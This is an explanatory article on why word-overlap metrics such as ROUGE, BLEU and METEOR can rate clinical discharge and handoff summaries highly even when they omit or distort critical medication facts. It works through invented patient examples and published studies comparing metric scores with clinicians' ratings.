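# Why word-overlap scores can reward clinical summaries that omit critical facts, and how clinicians judge summaries

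## What clinical summaries are for and how they are scored

A clinical summary is a short account of a patient's illness and care. It lets the next doctor, nurse or pharmacist act without reading the whole medical record, which can contain hundreds of notes after a long hospital stay. Clinicians have traditionally written these summaries, but many hospitals now use large language models (AI systems that generate text) to write a first draft.

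Anyone who builds or buys such a system needs to know whether its summaries are good enough to use. One common method is to count how many words a machine-written summary shares with a clinician's summary for the same patient. This costs little and takes seconds. But a patient's safety may depend on only a few words in the clinician's summary, and a machine-written summary can match most of the others while leaving out a drug change that the next doctor needs to know about.

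### The documents and their readers

When a patient leaves hospital, a discharge summary goes to their general practitioner (GP) or other regular doctor. It gives the diagnoses, key findings, treatment, medication changes and recommendations for further care (Bentheim, Fehring and colleagues, *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, 2026). It also lists tasks for the GP. In *General practice follow-up after hospital discharge in older adults* (2026), Klepacz, Long and colleagues reviewed the UK records of 263 patients aged 65 or over who had recently left hospital. In 160 cases, the discharge summary included requests for the GP practice, 551 in total. Of these, 384 concerned medication: 266 to start a new repeat prescription, 76 to stop a drug and 42 to change a dose.

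The brief hospital course is a narrative section of the discharge summary. It covers what the hospital did for the patient and why, and any follow-up the patient needs. It is hard to write because the clinician must condense a long record into a short account. For *What's in a Summary?*, Adams, Alsentzer and colleagues (2021) collected records of almost 110,000 hospital stays at Columbia University's medical center. The average stay had about 19 notes totaling about 11,800 words, which the clinician had reduced to about 260 words.

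A consultation note records a single visit. Its reader may be the same doctor six months later, or a colleague who has never met the patient. AI scribes, which draft the note from a recording of the conversation, now do much of the typing. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, has built a scribe into its software. The scribe also queues orders for the clinician to review.

Handoff notes are used for the shortest time. A nurse or doctor ending a shift leaves one for whoever takes over, and the reader may have to act on it within minutes. Duke's innovation institute, DIHI (2026), built a system for the cardiothoracic intensive care unit that retrieves relevant notes and sends incoming physicians a standardized summary by email or Microsoft Teams.

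A chart summary condenses a patient's record, sometimes years of it, for a clinician who is about to see the patient. At Stanford's hospitals, clinicians can use a tool called ChatEHR to ask questions of a language model that has access to the patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries were the most common task, at 30% of queries.

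### One patient and three kinds of fact

Ruth Ellery, an invented patient, is 74 and takes apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood clots), for an irregular heartbeat, and ibuprofen for a sore knee. She comes into hospital dizzy and passing black stools. An endoscopy shows a bleeding stomach ulcer. The team stops the ibuprofen permanently because it probably caused the ulcer. They pause the apixaban for three days, then restart it at the old dose, 5 mg twice a day. They also start omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, and want her to stay on it for as long as she takes apixaban, to guard against another bleed. She needs a second endoscopy in eight weeks to check that the ulcer has healed.

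Ruth's GP still has a repeat prescription for ibuprofen on file. If the discharge summary leaves out the medication change, the GP has no reason to cancel the prescription, and Ruth goes back to taking the drug that probably harmed her, alongside another that makes bleeding worse.

The diagnosis determines what the GP looks for next. If the summary said "anaemia" instead of "bleeding stomach ulcer", the GP might order tests that Ruth has already had, and might not know that she needs the second endoscopy.

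The reason for a treatment tends to matter later. At a medication review next year, the GP will see that the patient takes an acid-reducing drug but has no stomach pain, and could reasonably stop the drug unless they know it was prescribed because of the apixaban.

Under Australia's national indicators, a discharge summary should include "medication therapy changes and explanations for changes", according to *Pharmacist–Physician Collaboration to Improve the Accuracy of Medication Information*. *Quality of discharge summaries prepared by first year internal medicine residents* reports that, in 90 summaries by new doctors at three Canadian teaching hospitals, the reason for a medication change was missing in 13 of the 82 cases where it applied. No other item was missing in more than about 6% of cases.

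Readers may consider other parts of a summary more important than medication. In the relevance ratings that Bentheim and colleagues used to weight their scoring instrument, discharge diagnoses had the highest mean, 4.91, followed by the plan for treatment and tests after discharge at 4.79. Medication had 4.45, slightly below spelling and grammar. Medication ranks much higher in studies of what goes wrong after discharge.

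### Omission, fabrication and distortion

Evaluating a summary involves up to three texts. The source record is the material being summarized. For Ruth, this is her admission note, endoscopy report, daily progress notes and drug chart, and for an AI scribe it is the transcript of the consultation. The candidate summary is the one under evaluation, and the reference summary, usually written by a clinician, is the standard it is compared with.

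An omission is a clinically relevant fact in the source record that the summary leaves out. Ruth's candidate summary has an omission if it doesn't mention that the team stopped her ibuprofen. A fabrication is a statement that the source record does not support, such as a normal colonoscopy when she never had one. Many papers call this a hallucination. A distortion is a real fact that the summary changes, such as listing apixaban at 2.5 mg instead of 5 mg, or putting ibuprofen among the drugs to continue.

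Research groups define these errors slightly differently. At Stanford, Shah and colleagues counted hallucinations, which match fabrications here, and "inaccuracies", which contradict the record and so match distortions. Their example of an inaccuracy is a laboratory value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5. Both are errors in what the summary contains, so the count does not cover omissions.

Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, had clinicians sort errors into "Not in Notes", "Incorrect" and "Missing". In one example of an incorrect detail, the summary listed an antibiotic as preventive when doctors had prescribed it for a suspected infection. Another sentence recorded an admission to the infectious disease service but omitted the cause, that the patient had been spitting up blood. The clinicians also marked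 incorrect and missing details as critical if the mistake could harm the patient's present and future treatment. Other studies define critical errors differently, but the shared idea is an omission, fabrication or distortion that could change care or cause harm.

Even here, the "Missing" category did not cover every kind of omission. The clinicians judged whether each element that the researchers had highlighted in the summary lacked an important detail, and the researchers could not highlight a drug that appeared nowhere in the summary.

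An experienced GP may notice a wrong dose in a discharge summary because it looks odd, but an omission is harder to spot. *A retrospective analysis of discharge summaries from a tertiary care hospital* reports that 62% of summaries in one hospital's cancer unit had an entry for stopped medicines. Where the entry was blank, the reader could hardly tell whether nothing had changed or the doctor had forgotten to fill it in.

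### Harm after discharge

Patients are often harmed in the weeks after they leave hospital, and medicines cause much of this harm. Studies cited in *GPs' perceptions of unintelligible text or codes in discharge summaries* found that 19% to 28% of patients had an adverse event within 30 days, and attributed 72% of those events to medication. A systematic review cited in *Medication information completeness in discharge summaries from a Norwegian rural hospital* found that nearly half of adult and elderly patients had a medication error or an unintended discrepancy after a hospital stay. These figures cover every cause, including patients who misunderstand their tablets and pharmacies that supply the wrong ones, so they do not show how much of the harm comes from the summary.

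The same paper on GPs' perceptions cites a study of heart failure patients in which incomplete discharge summaries were associated with a higher risk of readmission. The summaries may not have caused the readmissions, since a rushed ward might produce both poor summaries and poor care. Studies of improved summaries help test whether the summaries themselves matter. According to *Elderly at risk in care transitions*, systematically checking patients' medicines and adding a medication report to the discharge summary reduced both medication errors and the use of health care.

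Klepacz and colleagues tracked individual requests from the summary through to what happened to the patient. For 33 (20.6%) of the 160 patients whose summary asked the GP practice to act, the practice did not carry out at least one request and gave no explanation. Seven patients (4.4%) came to harm, and five of them went back into hospital. Most missed requests concerned medication, usually a new repeat prescription that the practice never set up.

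These were failures by the practices, and in many cases the summary had included the request. But common reasons for the failures included unclear requests and missing information in the summaries. In one case, a practice failed to carry out a test because the hospital's request was unclear. The patient then had a repeat infection and spent nine days in hospital.

Coroners' findings show how serious a single fact can be. In a UK case published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2021), Mrs McLean went without her anticoagulant, edoxaban, after a new medication chart replaced the old one. Thirteen days later she went into hospital with a stroke, and she died. The coroner found it more likely than not that the drug may have prevented her death. The coroner was also concerned that her GP practice had never received an earlier discharge summary.

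AusDoc's *Hospital failed to restart patient's warfarin* describes an Australian case in which a hospital stopped a 76-year-old man's anticoagulant and left it to his GP to restart. The hospital sent the discharge summary to the wrong clinic, and the summary wrongly recommended a different type of anticoagulant. The man died of a blood clot in the lung three days after discharge.

### How widely hospitals use AI summaries

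The best figures for the United States come from a national hospital survey run from April to October 2025. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals. They estimate that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. AI scribes were the most common application, at 73%. Hospitals also used AI to generate discharge summaries for patients (34%) and to summarize charts for nursing handoffs (33%) and for patients moving to another care setting (26%). A hospital counts as a user even if only one ward has the tool, so these percentages don't measure how many summaries AI writes.

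Doctors report lower but fast-growing use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians used AI to generate chart summaries, up from 12% in 2024, and 30% used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes.

Most figures on how much clinicians use AI summaries come from the suppliers. Epic reports that clinicians use its chart summary feature more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025. Nurses at UNC Health in North Carolina have generated more than a million end-of-shift notes with AI, according to Epic's *Nurses save time and keep families connected using AI*.

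In most of these uses, a clinician is supposed to check the draft, and some hospitals let the clinician decide whether to use it. When Stanford University (2026) tested AI-drafted discharge summaries on a 24-bed unit, the 11 physicians received a draft for each patient by secure email every morning and could ignore it.

### Two ways to evaluate a summary

A hospital or developer can ask clinicians to judge the summaries, or can have a program compare them with reference summaries.

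Clinician review is slow because the clinician has to know what is in the source record. Adams and colleagues (2023) recruited six clinicians who had permission to see the patients' records. The researchers first picked out by hand every condition, drug, procedure and action in the summaries, built a special interface, and sat with the clinicians while they worked. The task took about ten hours over four days and covered 29 summaries, based on 703 notes, which was all the clinicians had time for. At the same pace, 1,000 summaries would take about 345 hours, and a new version of the summarization software would need another round of review.

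In a larger exercise, DIHI had two critical care reviewers validate 8,924 outputs of its handover system. Few developers can get that much expert time whenever they change a model.

Automatic scoring compares a model's summary with one a clinician has already written. A hospital's archive holds thousands of past stays, each with its notes and a discharge summary. The developer removes the discharge summary, has the model write a new one from the remaining notes, and runs a program that counts the words or word sequences the two summaries share. The best-known overlap scores are ROUGE, which came from research on summarization, and BLEU, which came from machine translation.

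Overlap scores appeal to developers because they are fast, inexpensive and easy to compare. The same two texts always get the same score, so a developer can rank many systems on one set of patients, and another group with access to the data can check the ranking. In 2021, Adams and colleagues used ROUGE scores to compare eight ways of picking sentences from the notes. They also used overlap to train a model to pick sentences, labelling as correct the ones that raised the score most. When developers train a system this way, the overlap score affects what it puts into a summary as well as how they grade it.

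The method depends on the reference summary fairly representing what the next reader needs. Adams and colleagues described their own references as "silver-standard", one grade below gold. The method also doesn't use the source record. For Ruth Ellery, the program would compare the candidate only with the paragraph her hospital doctor wrote, not with her endoscopy report or drug chart.

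## How overlap scores are calculated and why a missing drug change costs little

To compute an overlap score, a program first splits each text into a list of words, usually converting everything to lower case and removing punctuation. It then counts the single words or short runs of words that the texts share. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "warfarin stopped" is a 2-gram, or bigram.

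These scores are standard in research on clinical text. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022) identifies 18 earlier studies of software that writes clinical notes and reports, 13 of which used automatic scores, typically ROUGE.

### ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in 2004. Its ROUGE-N version counts n-grams, so ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of consecutive words.

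Recall = matching n-grams ÷ n-grams in the reference

Precision = matching n-grams ÷ n-grams in the candidate

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Each n-gram in the reference can match only once. If the reference contains "in" once and the candidate contains it twice, the program counts one match. F1 simplifies to twice the number of matches divided by the total number of n-grams in the two texts, and the calculations below use this form.

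ROUGE began as a measure of recall, but many studies now report F1 because length alone can raise a candidate's recall. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), which tests how well models correct errors in clinical notes, uses the F1 version of ROUGE-1.

ROUGE-L takes word order into account. The program finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. It divides the length of that sequence by the number of words in the reference to get recall, and by the number in the candidate to get precision. It then combines the two as before.

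### BLEU and METEOR

In their 2002 paper *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues explained that machine translation developers changed their systems daily, while human evaluations could take weeks or months. They wanted a quick score that would help developers drop bad ideas early.

BLEU is based on precision, but it clips the count for each word at the largest number of times the word occurs in any one reference. Without clipping, the candidate "the the the the the the the" would score 7/7 against any reference containing "the". In the BLEU paper's example, "the" occurs at most twice in any one reference, so the candidate scores 2/7.

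BLEU calculates this clipped precision for runs of one, two, three and four words (p1 to p4) and takes their geometric mean. Precision alone would still favor very short texts, since the two-word candidate "of the" can score 2/2. BLEU therefore multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty (BP), which depends on the length of the candidate (c) and the length of the reference (r).

BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

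BP = 1 if c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Papineni and colleagues left out recall because they compared each translation with several references. One translator might write "always" and another "invariably", and a good translation needs only one of these words. This reason doesn't apply when there is only one reference, as there usually is for a clinical summary.

Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, argued that BLEU's brevity penalty does not make up for its lack of recall. They compared scores with human ratings of seven Chinese-to-English translation systems. Recall alone correlated at 0.94 with the ratings, compared with 0.82 for BLEU.

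METEOR pairs up words one to one. It accepts identical words, then words with the same stem ("bleed" and "bleeding"), then synonyms from a dictionary. From these matches it calculates precision (P) and recall (R), giving recall much more weight:

Fmean = 10PR ÷ (R + 9P)

The program then reduces this figure by up to half if the matching words are scattered or in a different order. Banerjee and Lavie wanted a score that worked for individual sentences as well as for whole systems.

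### A worked example

Take another invented patient, who was on the anticoagulant warfarin for atrial fibrillation, a form of irregular heartbeat. The clinician's reference summary has 20 words:

"Admitted with atrial fibrillation. Warfarin stopped because of gastrointestinal bleeding. Apixaban to start in two weeks. Follow up with cardiology."

Four candidate summaries compete against it:

- Candidate A deletes the sentence about warfarin and is otherwise identical.
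- Candidate B changes "weeks" to "days" and is otherwise identical.
- Candidate C is complete but reworded: "Patient presented in AF. Anticoagulation with warfarin was discontinued after a GI bleed; begin apixaban in a fortnight. Cardiology review arranged."
- Candidate D copies the reference and adds a true sentence at the end: "Penicillin allergy noted on admission."

The scores below use lower case and no stemming, so "bleed" and "bleeding" count as different words.

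| Candidate | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | Matching bigrams | ROUGE-2 F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: warfarin sentence missing | 14/14 = 1.00 | 14/20 = 0.70 | 0.82 | 12 of 13 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| B: "days" for "weeks" | 19/20 = 0.95 | 19/20 = 0.95 | 0.95 | 17 of 19 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| C: complete, reworded | 5/21 = 0.24 | 5/20 = 0.25 | 0.24 | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| D: complete, with allergy added | 20/25 = 0.80 | 20/20 = 1.00 | 0.89 | 19 of 24 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

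All 14 words in Candidate A appear in the 20-word reference, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 2 × 14 ÷ (14 + 20), or 0.82. Those 14 words form 13 bigrams, and 12 of them match. The exception is "fibrillation apixaban", which joins the words on either side of the missing sentence. The reference has 19 bigrams, so the ROUGE-2 F1 is 2 × 12 ÷ (13 + 19), or 0.75.

In Candidate B, 19 of the 20 words match. The changed word breaks two bigrams, "two weeks" and "weeks follow", so 17 of the 19 bigrams match.

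Candidate C shares only five words with the reference: "with", "warfarin", "apixaban", "in" and "cardiology". Its F1 is 2 × 5 ÷ (21 + 20), or 0.24. No two of those words are adjacent in both texts, so ROUGE-2 and BLEU are zero.

Candidate D matches every word of the reference, but its five extra words lower its F1 to 2 × 20 ÷ (25 + 20), or 0.89, which is below Candidate B's. ROUGE-L equals ROUGE-1 for all four candidates because the shared words appear in the same order.

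A doctor would rank them very differently. A GP who reads Candidate A does not learn that the patient had a bleed or that the hospital stopped the warfarin. The patient may keep taking warfarin at home and then add apixaban two weeks later, and taking two anticoagulants together soon after a bleed could be fatal.

A clinician who followed Candidate B, the highest scorer, would start the patient on apixaban after two days, when the source of the bleeding may not have healed, instead of after two weeks. Candidates C and D would both lead to the right care, and D might also stop someone from prescribing penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it.

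Candidate A loses more under BLEU than under ROUGE, but only because it is short. The geometric mean of Candidate A's four precisions is 0.86, the same as Candidate B's to two decimal places. Multiplying by the brevity penalty, 0.65, lowers the score to 0.56. Six words of padding in place of the warfarin sentence would remove the penalty but would also lower precision.

### Equal weight for every word

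In ROUGE-1, "warfarin" counts as much as "with", so the penalty for an omission depends on how many words are missing and how long the reference is. If a candidate copies a reference of n words but leaves out k of them, its F1 falls by k ÷ (2n − k).

For Candidate A, the loss is 6 ÷ 34, or 0.18, which is noticeable. But real summaries are longer, averaging about 260 words in the Columbia records. In a summary of that length, leaving out the same six-word sentence lowers the score by 6 ÷ 514, or 0.012. Leaving out "The patient was pleasant and cooperative", which also has six words, lowers it by the same amount.

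Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) measured such losses in *Objectify, Don't Delete*. They took 40 expert-written clinical notes from ACI-bench, a public collection of consultation transcripts and notes, introduced one defect at a time, and scored each altered note against the original. Deleting a modifier, such as a dose or the side of the body, lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.007. Deleting 15% of the words at random lowered it by 0.081, as the formula above predicts.

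The researchers planted 11 kinds of defect in the notes, and a stylistic one lowered ROUGE-1 the most. Rewriting the patient's main complaint as a wordy narrative lowered the score by 0.030, while adding an invented normal examination finding lowered it by 0.016. The researchers work for Suki, which sells an AI scribe, and were arguing for their own method of checking notes. However, the ROUGE figures come from simple counting, and anyone can repeat the test on the public notes.

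Some scores give words different weights. *Meteor 1.3* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2011) introduced a version of METEOR that distinguishes content words from function words such as "of" and "the". This would make "warfarin" count for more than "with", but not for more than "cardiology", which is also a content word, although leaving out the drug may be far more dangerous.

### Short words that change the meaning

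A single word can indicate whether a drug is continuing, how much to give, or whether the patient has a disease. If a candidate copies the reference but adds "not" to make "Warfarin not stopped", 20 of its 21 words match. Its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.98, higher than any of the four candidates in the table. Replacing "stopped" with "continued" gives 0.95. In a 260-word summary, either change would lower the score by less than 0.005.

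Swapping the two drug names is worse. The GP would then read that the hospital stopped apixaban because of the bleeding and that the patient should start warfarin in two weeks. The candidate summary contains exactly the same words as the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is a perfect 1.00. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L depend on word order, so they fall to 0.79 and 0.90, but both are still far above any of Candidate C's scores.

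Gupta and colleagues saw the same effect when they moved a sentence from the assessment and plan into the patient's history, which left ROUGE-1 unchanged. Adding "history of" to a condition the patient still had, which could make a current illness look like an old one, lowered the score by 0.003, and changing the patient's sex lowered it by 0.004.

Some ROUGE programs can remove very common words before counting, so that the score depends on content words. This can make negation errors even harder to detect, because many lists of common words include "no" and "not". If the program deletes "not", the candidate "Warfarin not stopped" becomes a perfect match for the reference "Warfarin stopped".

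A single wrong word lowers the score more when n-grams are longer, because it stops every run that contains it from matching. Changing "weeks" to "days" affects one of Candidate B's 20 words, two of its 19 bigrams and four of its 17 four-word runs. But a harmless synonym in the same place would affect just as many, so Candidate B would have received the same scores if it had written "Apixaban to start in two wks".

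### Different words for the same facts

Two clinicians rarely describe a patient in the same words. Candidate C uses "AF" for atrial fibrillation, "discontinued" for stopped and "fortnight" for two weeks, and loses a match each time. Even professional-quality text scores poorly on word-overlap tests. When Papineni and colleagues scored two human translators against two reference translations, the better one got a BLEU score of 0.26 out of 1.

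*ROUGE 2.0* (Ganesan, 2018) gives an example from phone reviews in which the reference describes a bright, clear "display" and a candidate that says "screen" gets no credit for the word. To address this, Ganesan adds a synonym dictionary. METEOR has one too, and could match "begin" with "start" in Candidate C, as well as "bleed" with "bleeding". But it matches each word with at most one other, so "AF" cannot match both "atrial" and "fibrillation".

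Rewording often changes more words than a dangerous error does, so it lowers an overlap score more. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) found that paraphrasing spine MRI reports lowered BLEU by 14.2% and superficial changes to their structure lowered it by 12.6%. Changes that could mislead a doctor lowered it less, by 6.6% for reversing a negation and 5.3% for swapping one anatomical location for another.

In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on chest X-ray reports. They had a language model rewrite reports to contain either a clinically significant error, such as an 8 cm mass in place of a 3 cm one, or a harmless change. Clinicians checked the resulting 400 pairs. On a scale of 0 to 100, the reports with significant errors averaged 87.9 on ROUGE-L, and those with harmless changes averaged 66.0. The gap was wider for BLEU, at 78.5 against 41.9.

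The design of the test explains part of this difference. Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding text in the pairs with significant errors, but cut much of it from the pairs with harmless changes. The unchanged text raised the scores of the dangerous reports. The result is good evidence that the scores vary with the amount of changed text, but a developer can't use it to estimate how large the gap would be between two real systems.

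A wrong statement can also score higher by repeating the reference's phrases. *FactsR* (2025) gives the example of a patient with low blood sugar, where an incorrect sentence might outscore a correct one on BLEU and ROUGE if it shares enough wording with the reference, such as the list of symptoms.

### True facts that the reference leaves out

Precision penalizes padding. Without it, a model could score well by pasting in the whole source record. But the program doesn't check summaries against that record, so Candidate D loses 0.11 for mentioning a real penicillin allergy, the same as if the allergy were invented.

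Ganesan's phone reviews show how large this effect can be. One candidate was long and chatty, and mentioned that the phone was a present for a girlfriend. It captured 69% of the words in the reference, while a terse candidate captured 46%. But the long candidate's low precision reduced its F1 to 0.31, compared with 0.57 for the terse one. This penalty is reasonable for chatter about a present, but harmful if the extra text is an allergy that the clinician forgot to include in the reference.

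### Scoring by recall alone

If a developer reported only recall, candidate D would move to the top with 1.00, followed by B with 0.95, A with 0.70 and C with 0.25. METEOR, which weights recall heavily, also ranks D above B, at 0.98 to 0.95, when it counts only identical words.

Recall removes the penalty for true additions and penalizes omissions more than F1 does. Leaving out k words lowers recall by k ÷ n, which is nearly twice the drop in F1 for a long summary. In a 260-word summary, the missing warfarin sentence would lower recall by 0.023, compared with 0.012 for F1. That is still a very small drop, and leaving out six unimportant words would lower recall by the same amount.

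The other problems remain. Recall gives every word the same weight, so Candidate B still scores 0.95. "Warfarin not stopped" rises to a perfect 1.00 because recall does not penalize the extra word. Candidate C still scores lowest because recall, just as much as precision, depends on the clinician's exact wording.

Without precision, fabrications also don't lower the score as long as the candidate still contains the reference's words. A candidate that copied the reference and added three diagnoses the patient never had would score 1.00. Developers who use recall therefore need another way to limit length and check for invented statements.

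### Averages over a test set

Developers usually average scores over hundreds or thousands of summaries rather than look at one, and BLEU was designed to be used this way. Its designers, Papineni and colleagues, wrote that scores on individual sentences will often differ from human judgement. A system that writes "East Asian economy" scores lower if every reference has "economy of East Asia", but over a large test set such differences in wording should affect all systems about equally. In their test on 500 sentences, BLEU ranked three translation systems and two human translators in the same order as the human judges did.

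This works for differences in phrasing, which are frequent and mostly harmless. But serious errors may be rare, and a good summary for one patient doesn't help another whose summary omits that a drug was stopped.

Suppose two models each summarize 100 hospital stays, in about 260 words each. The first omits nothing critical and has an average ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.80. The second writes more like the hospital's own doctors, but five of its summaries leave out a six-word sentence about a stopped drug. It would average 0.81 with those sentences included, and omitting them lowers the average by less than 0.001. The developer still sees 0.81 against 0.80 and prefers the second model.

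Checking the summaries with the lowest scores would not reliably find the five patients either, because accurate summaries that use different words, like Candidate C, would be at the bottom of the list.

BLEU can also hide an omission because it adds up the lengths of all the candidate summaries before calculating the brevity penalty. If one summary is six words too short because a drug change is missing, and another is six words too long, the differences cancel out and neither summary incurs the penalty.

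### Choosing and training models on the score

Ganesan considers ROUGE's weaknesses less serious when researchers compare several systems on the same task, since they mainly want to know which one improves most on a baseline. This is fair if the systems make similar kinds of errors and differ mostly in how much content they cover, but it is a poor defense if one system paraphrases while another copies but sometimes gets a dose wrong. In *Why is ROUGE so popular*, Reiter (2022) wrote that he knew of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts how useful a summary is in practice.

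If Candidates A to D came from four different models, a developer who chose by ROUGE-1 F1 would pick the one that wrote "two days". Developers make similar choices many times in a project, whenever they compare prompts, settings or versions of a model. Each time, relying on the score makes them more likely to keep the version that copies the usual phrasing, even if it makes more small but serious errors.

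Public benchmarks can spread the same preference to other groups. *MEDEC* (2024), which tests whether models can find and correct medical errors in clinical notes, grades the corrections by averaging ROUGE-1 with two scores that use language models to compare meaning. Its designers chose these scores because they had correlated well with human judgements on clinical text. But when the right correction changes only the name of a diagnosis, a model that substitutes another wrong diagnosis still matches all the other words in the sentence.

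Training has a more direct effect because it changes what the model writes. Under a scheme like the one Adams and colleagues used to train their sentence-picking model, a sentence about a penicillin allergy gets no credit if the reference doesn't mention the allergy. The model learns to leave out such sentences, even for patients whose doctors would have wanted them included.

Other developers use reinforcement learning, which scores the text a model writes and makes high-scoring text more likely in future. In one common method, the model writes several versions of the same summary, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

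If the four candidates formed such a group and ROUGE-1 F1 were the reward, the average reward would be 0.73. Candidates A, B and D score above that, so the training step would make the model more likely to leave out that warfarin was stopped, more likely to write "two days", and less likely to produce the accurate, reworded summary.

In practice, one model would produce all the versions, and they would resemble each other more than these four do. A complete summary in the clinician's own words would score higher than any of them, so training would also push the model towards writing one. But once the model has learned the usual phrasing, little of the remaining reward depends on whether a drug, dose or date is right. In a 260-word summary, correcting "days" to "weeks" raises the F1 by 0.004, and a few chance matches on words like "the" and "with" can raise it by more.

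Developers have long tuned translation systems on automatic scores, and Denkowski and Lavie released a version of METEOR for that purpose. In medicine, Li and colleagues warn that training on a score that misses what clinicians value may encourage unsafe outputs. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) describes an alternative, in which a model learns to write consultation notes from a reward based on individual factual claims instead of shared words.

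## Summaries that score well on overlap and poorly with clinicians

The examples so far used invented summaries and planted errors. Several research groups have tested whether overlap scores mislead developers in practice. They asked people, usually clinicians, to judge summaries from real systems, and compared the judgements with the scores.

Some groups checked whether the system with the higher average score also got better ratings. Others calculated the correlation between scores and ratings across many summaries, where 1 means the two rise and fall together and 0 means they are unrelated.

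### Higher scores and lower ratings

When a patient in an emergency department needs a hospital bed, the emergency doctor writes a handoff note for the ward team. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built to draft these notes at a New York hospital. It used two language models. RoBERTa, from 2019, picked out the important sentences in the patient's record, and a small version of Llama 2, from 2023, turned them into a note. Simple rules filled in the test results, vital signs and medications.

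Three emergency physicians then rated two notes for each of 50 patients, one written by the system and one by the patient's own doctor. All ratings ran from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| | System's notes | Doctors' notes |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.494 | 0.251 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.322 | 0.088 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.391 | 0.154 |
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Readability | 4.00 | 4.64 |
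| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The system scored about twice as high as the doctors on ROUGE-1 and more than three times as high on ROUGE-2, but the physicians rated its notes lower on every quality in the table. Nobody gave a 1 on the safety scale, which meant a life-threatening risk. For the risk from missing information, the physicians gave the system's notes a 2 in 13 of 150 ratings and never gave the doctors' notes a 2. They were much less worried about invented statements, and always scored that risk a 4 or 5.

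The system's notes scored higher on word overlap, while clinicians rated the doctors' notes higher, but the overlap comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. The hospital's handoff notes varied in quality, so the researchers spent about 200 hours reworking them. They trained the system on 1,500 of the reworked notes and used the other 100 as references for testing. The system therefore learned to write in the style of the references, while the doctors had written their notes in real time, in their own style. Hartman and colleagues add that the doctors' notes were more concise, used more jargon, and often contained knowledge that was not in the source notes.

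Differences in wording could account for much of the gap in ROUGE scores. They don't explain the ratings so easily, because the three physicians who rated the notes had also helped rework the references. A developer could not have used ROUGE to decide whether this system wrote as well as a doctor. The study doesn't settle whether a developer could use ROUGE to pick the better of two systems.

Yalunin, Umerenkov and Kokh (2022) compared two systems in *Abstractive summarization of hospitalisation histories with transformer networks*, using records from dozens of hospitals in one Russian city. The older design, from 2017, could copy words from the record. The newer one combined two language models, Longformer (2020) to read the record and BERT (2018) to write the summary. Each system wrote three sections of the discharge note, and two doctors rated the results from 1 to 10.

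| Section | ROUGE-1 F1, older / newer | Doctor 1, older / newer | Doctor 2, older / newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.56 / 0.67 | 7.5 / 7.1 | 5.7 / 5.5 |
| Tests performed | 0.27 / 0.48 | 5.6 / 5.0 | 4.5 / 4.9 |
| Recommendations | 0.44 / 0.64 | 4.7 / 5.7 | 4.9 / 6.5 |

The newer system had the higher ROUGE-1 score in every section, but the recommendations were the only section where both doctors preferred it. They disagreed about the tests. For treatment, both rated the older system slightly higher, by 0.2 and 0.4 points. With two doctors and such small differences, this is best read as a tie, but neither doctor noticed an improvement from the newer system's 0.11 gain in ROUGE-1.

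The doctors also rated the text from the real discharge note and a random text, such as the recommendations for a different patient. The random texts had ROUGE-1 scores of 0.05 to 0.16, and the doctors gave them average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6. Overlap can clearly separate a relevant summary from an irrelevant one, but it is less reliable when both are plausible, as they usually are when developers compare summaries.

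Each system also made small mistakes that hardly affect the score. In one published example, the older system gave an antibiotic dose as 22.5 g when the real note had 4.5 g. In another, the newer system wrote that a patient had an operation under general anesthesia when the anesthesia was local.

### The same reference for the raters and the program

Some of these disagreements could arise because the reference summary lacks things that clinicians value. Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023) ruled out that explanation in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* by asking people to judge how well each summary matched the reference, which is what ROUGE is supposed to measure.

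The summaries came from six systems in a 2022 competition to summarize the evidence on medical treatments. Two annotators with biomedical training checked whether each of 597 summaries covered the same patients, treatment and outcome as the reference, and whether it reported the same effect with the same confidence. ROUGE's correlation with each of these judgements was within 0.04 of zero.

Five raters also compared the systems in pairs. The system with the second-highest ROUGE score came last, and the one with the fifth-highest came first. The other four were within one place of their ROUGE rank, so the poor overall match depends on two systems. The near-zero correlations are stronger evidence because they come from hundreds of summaries.

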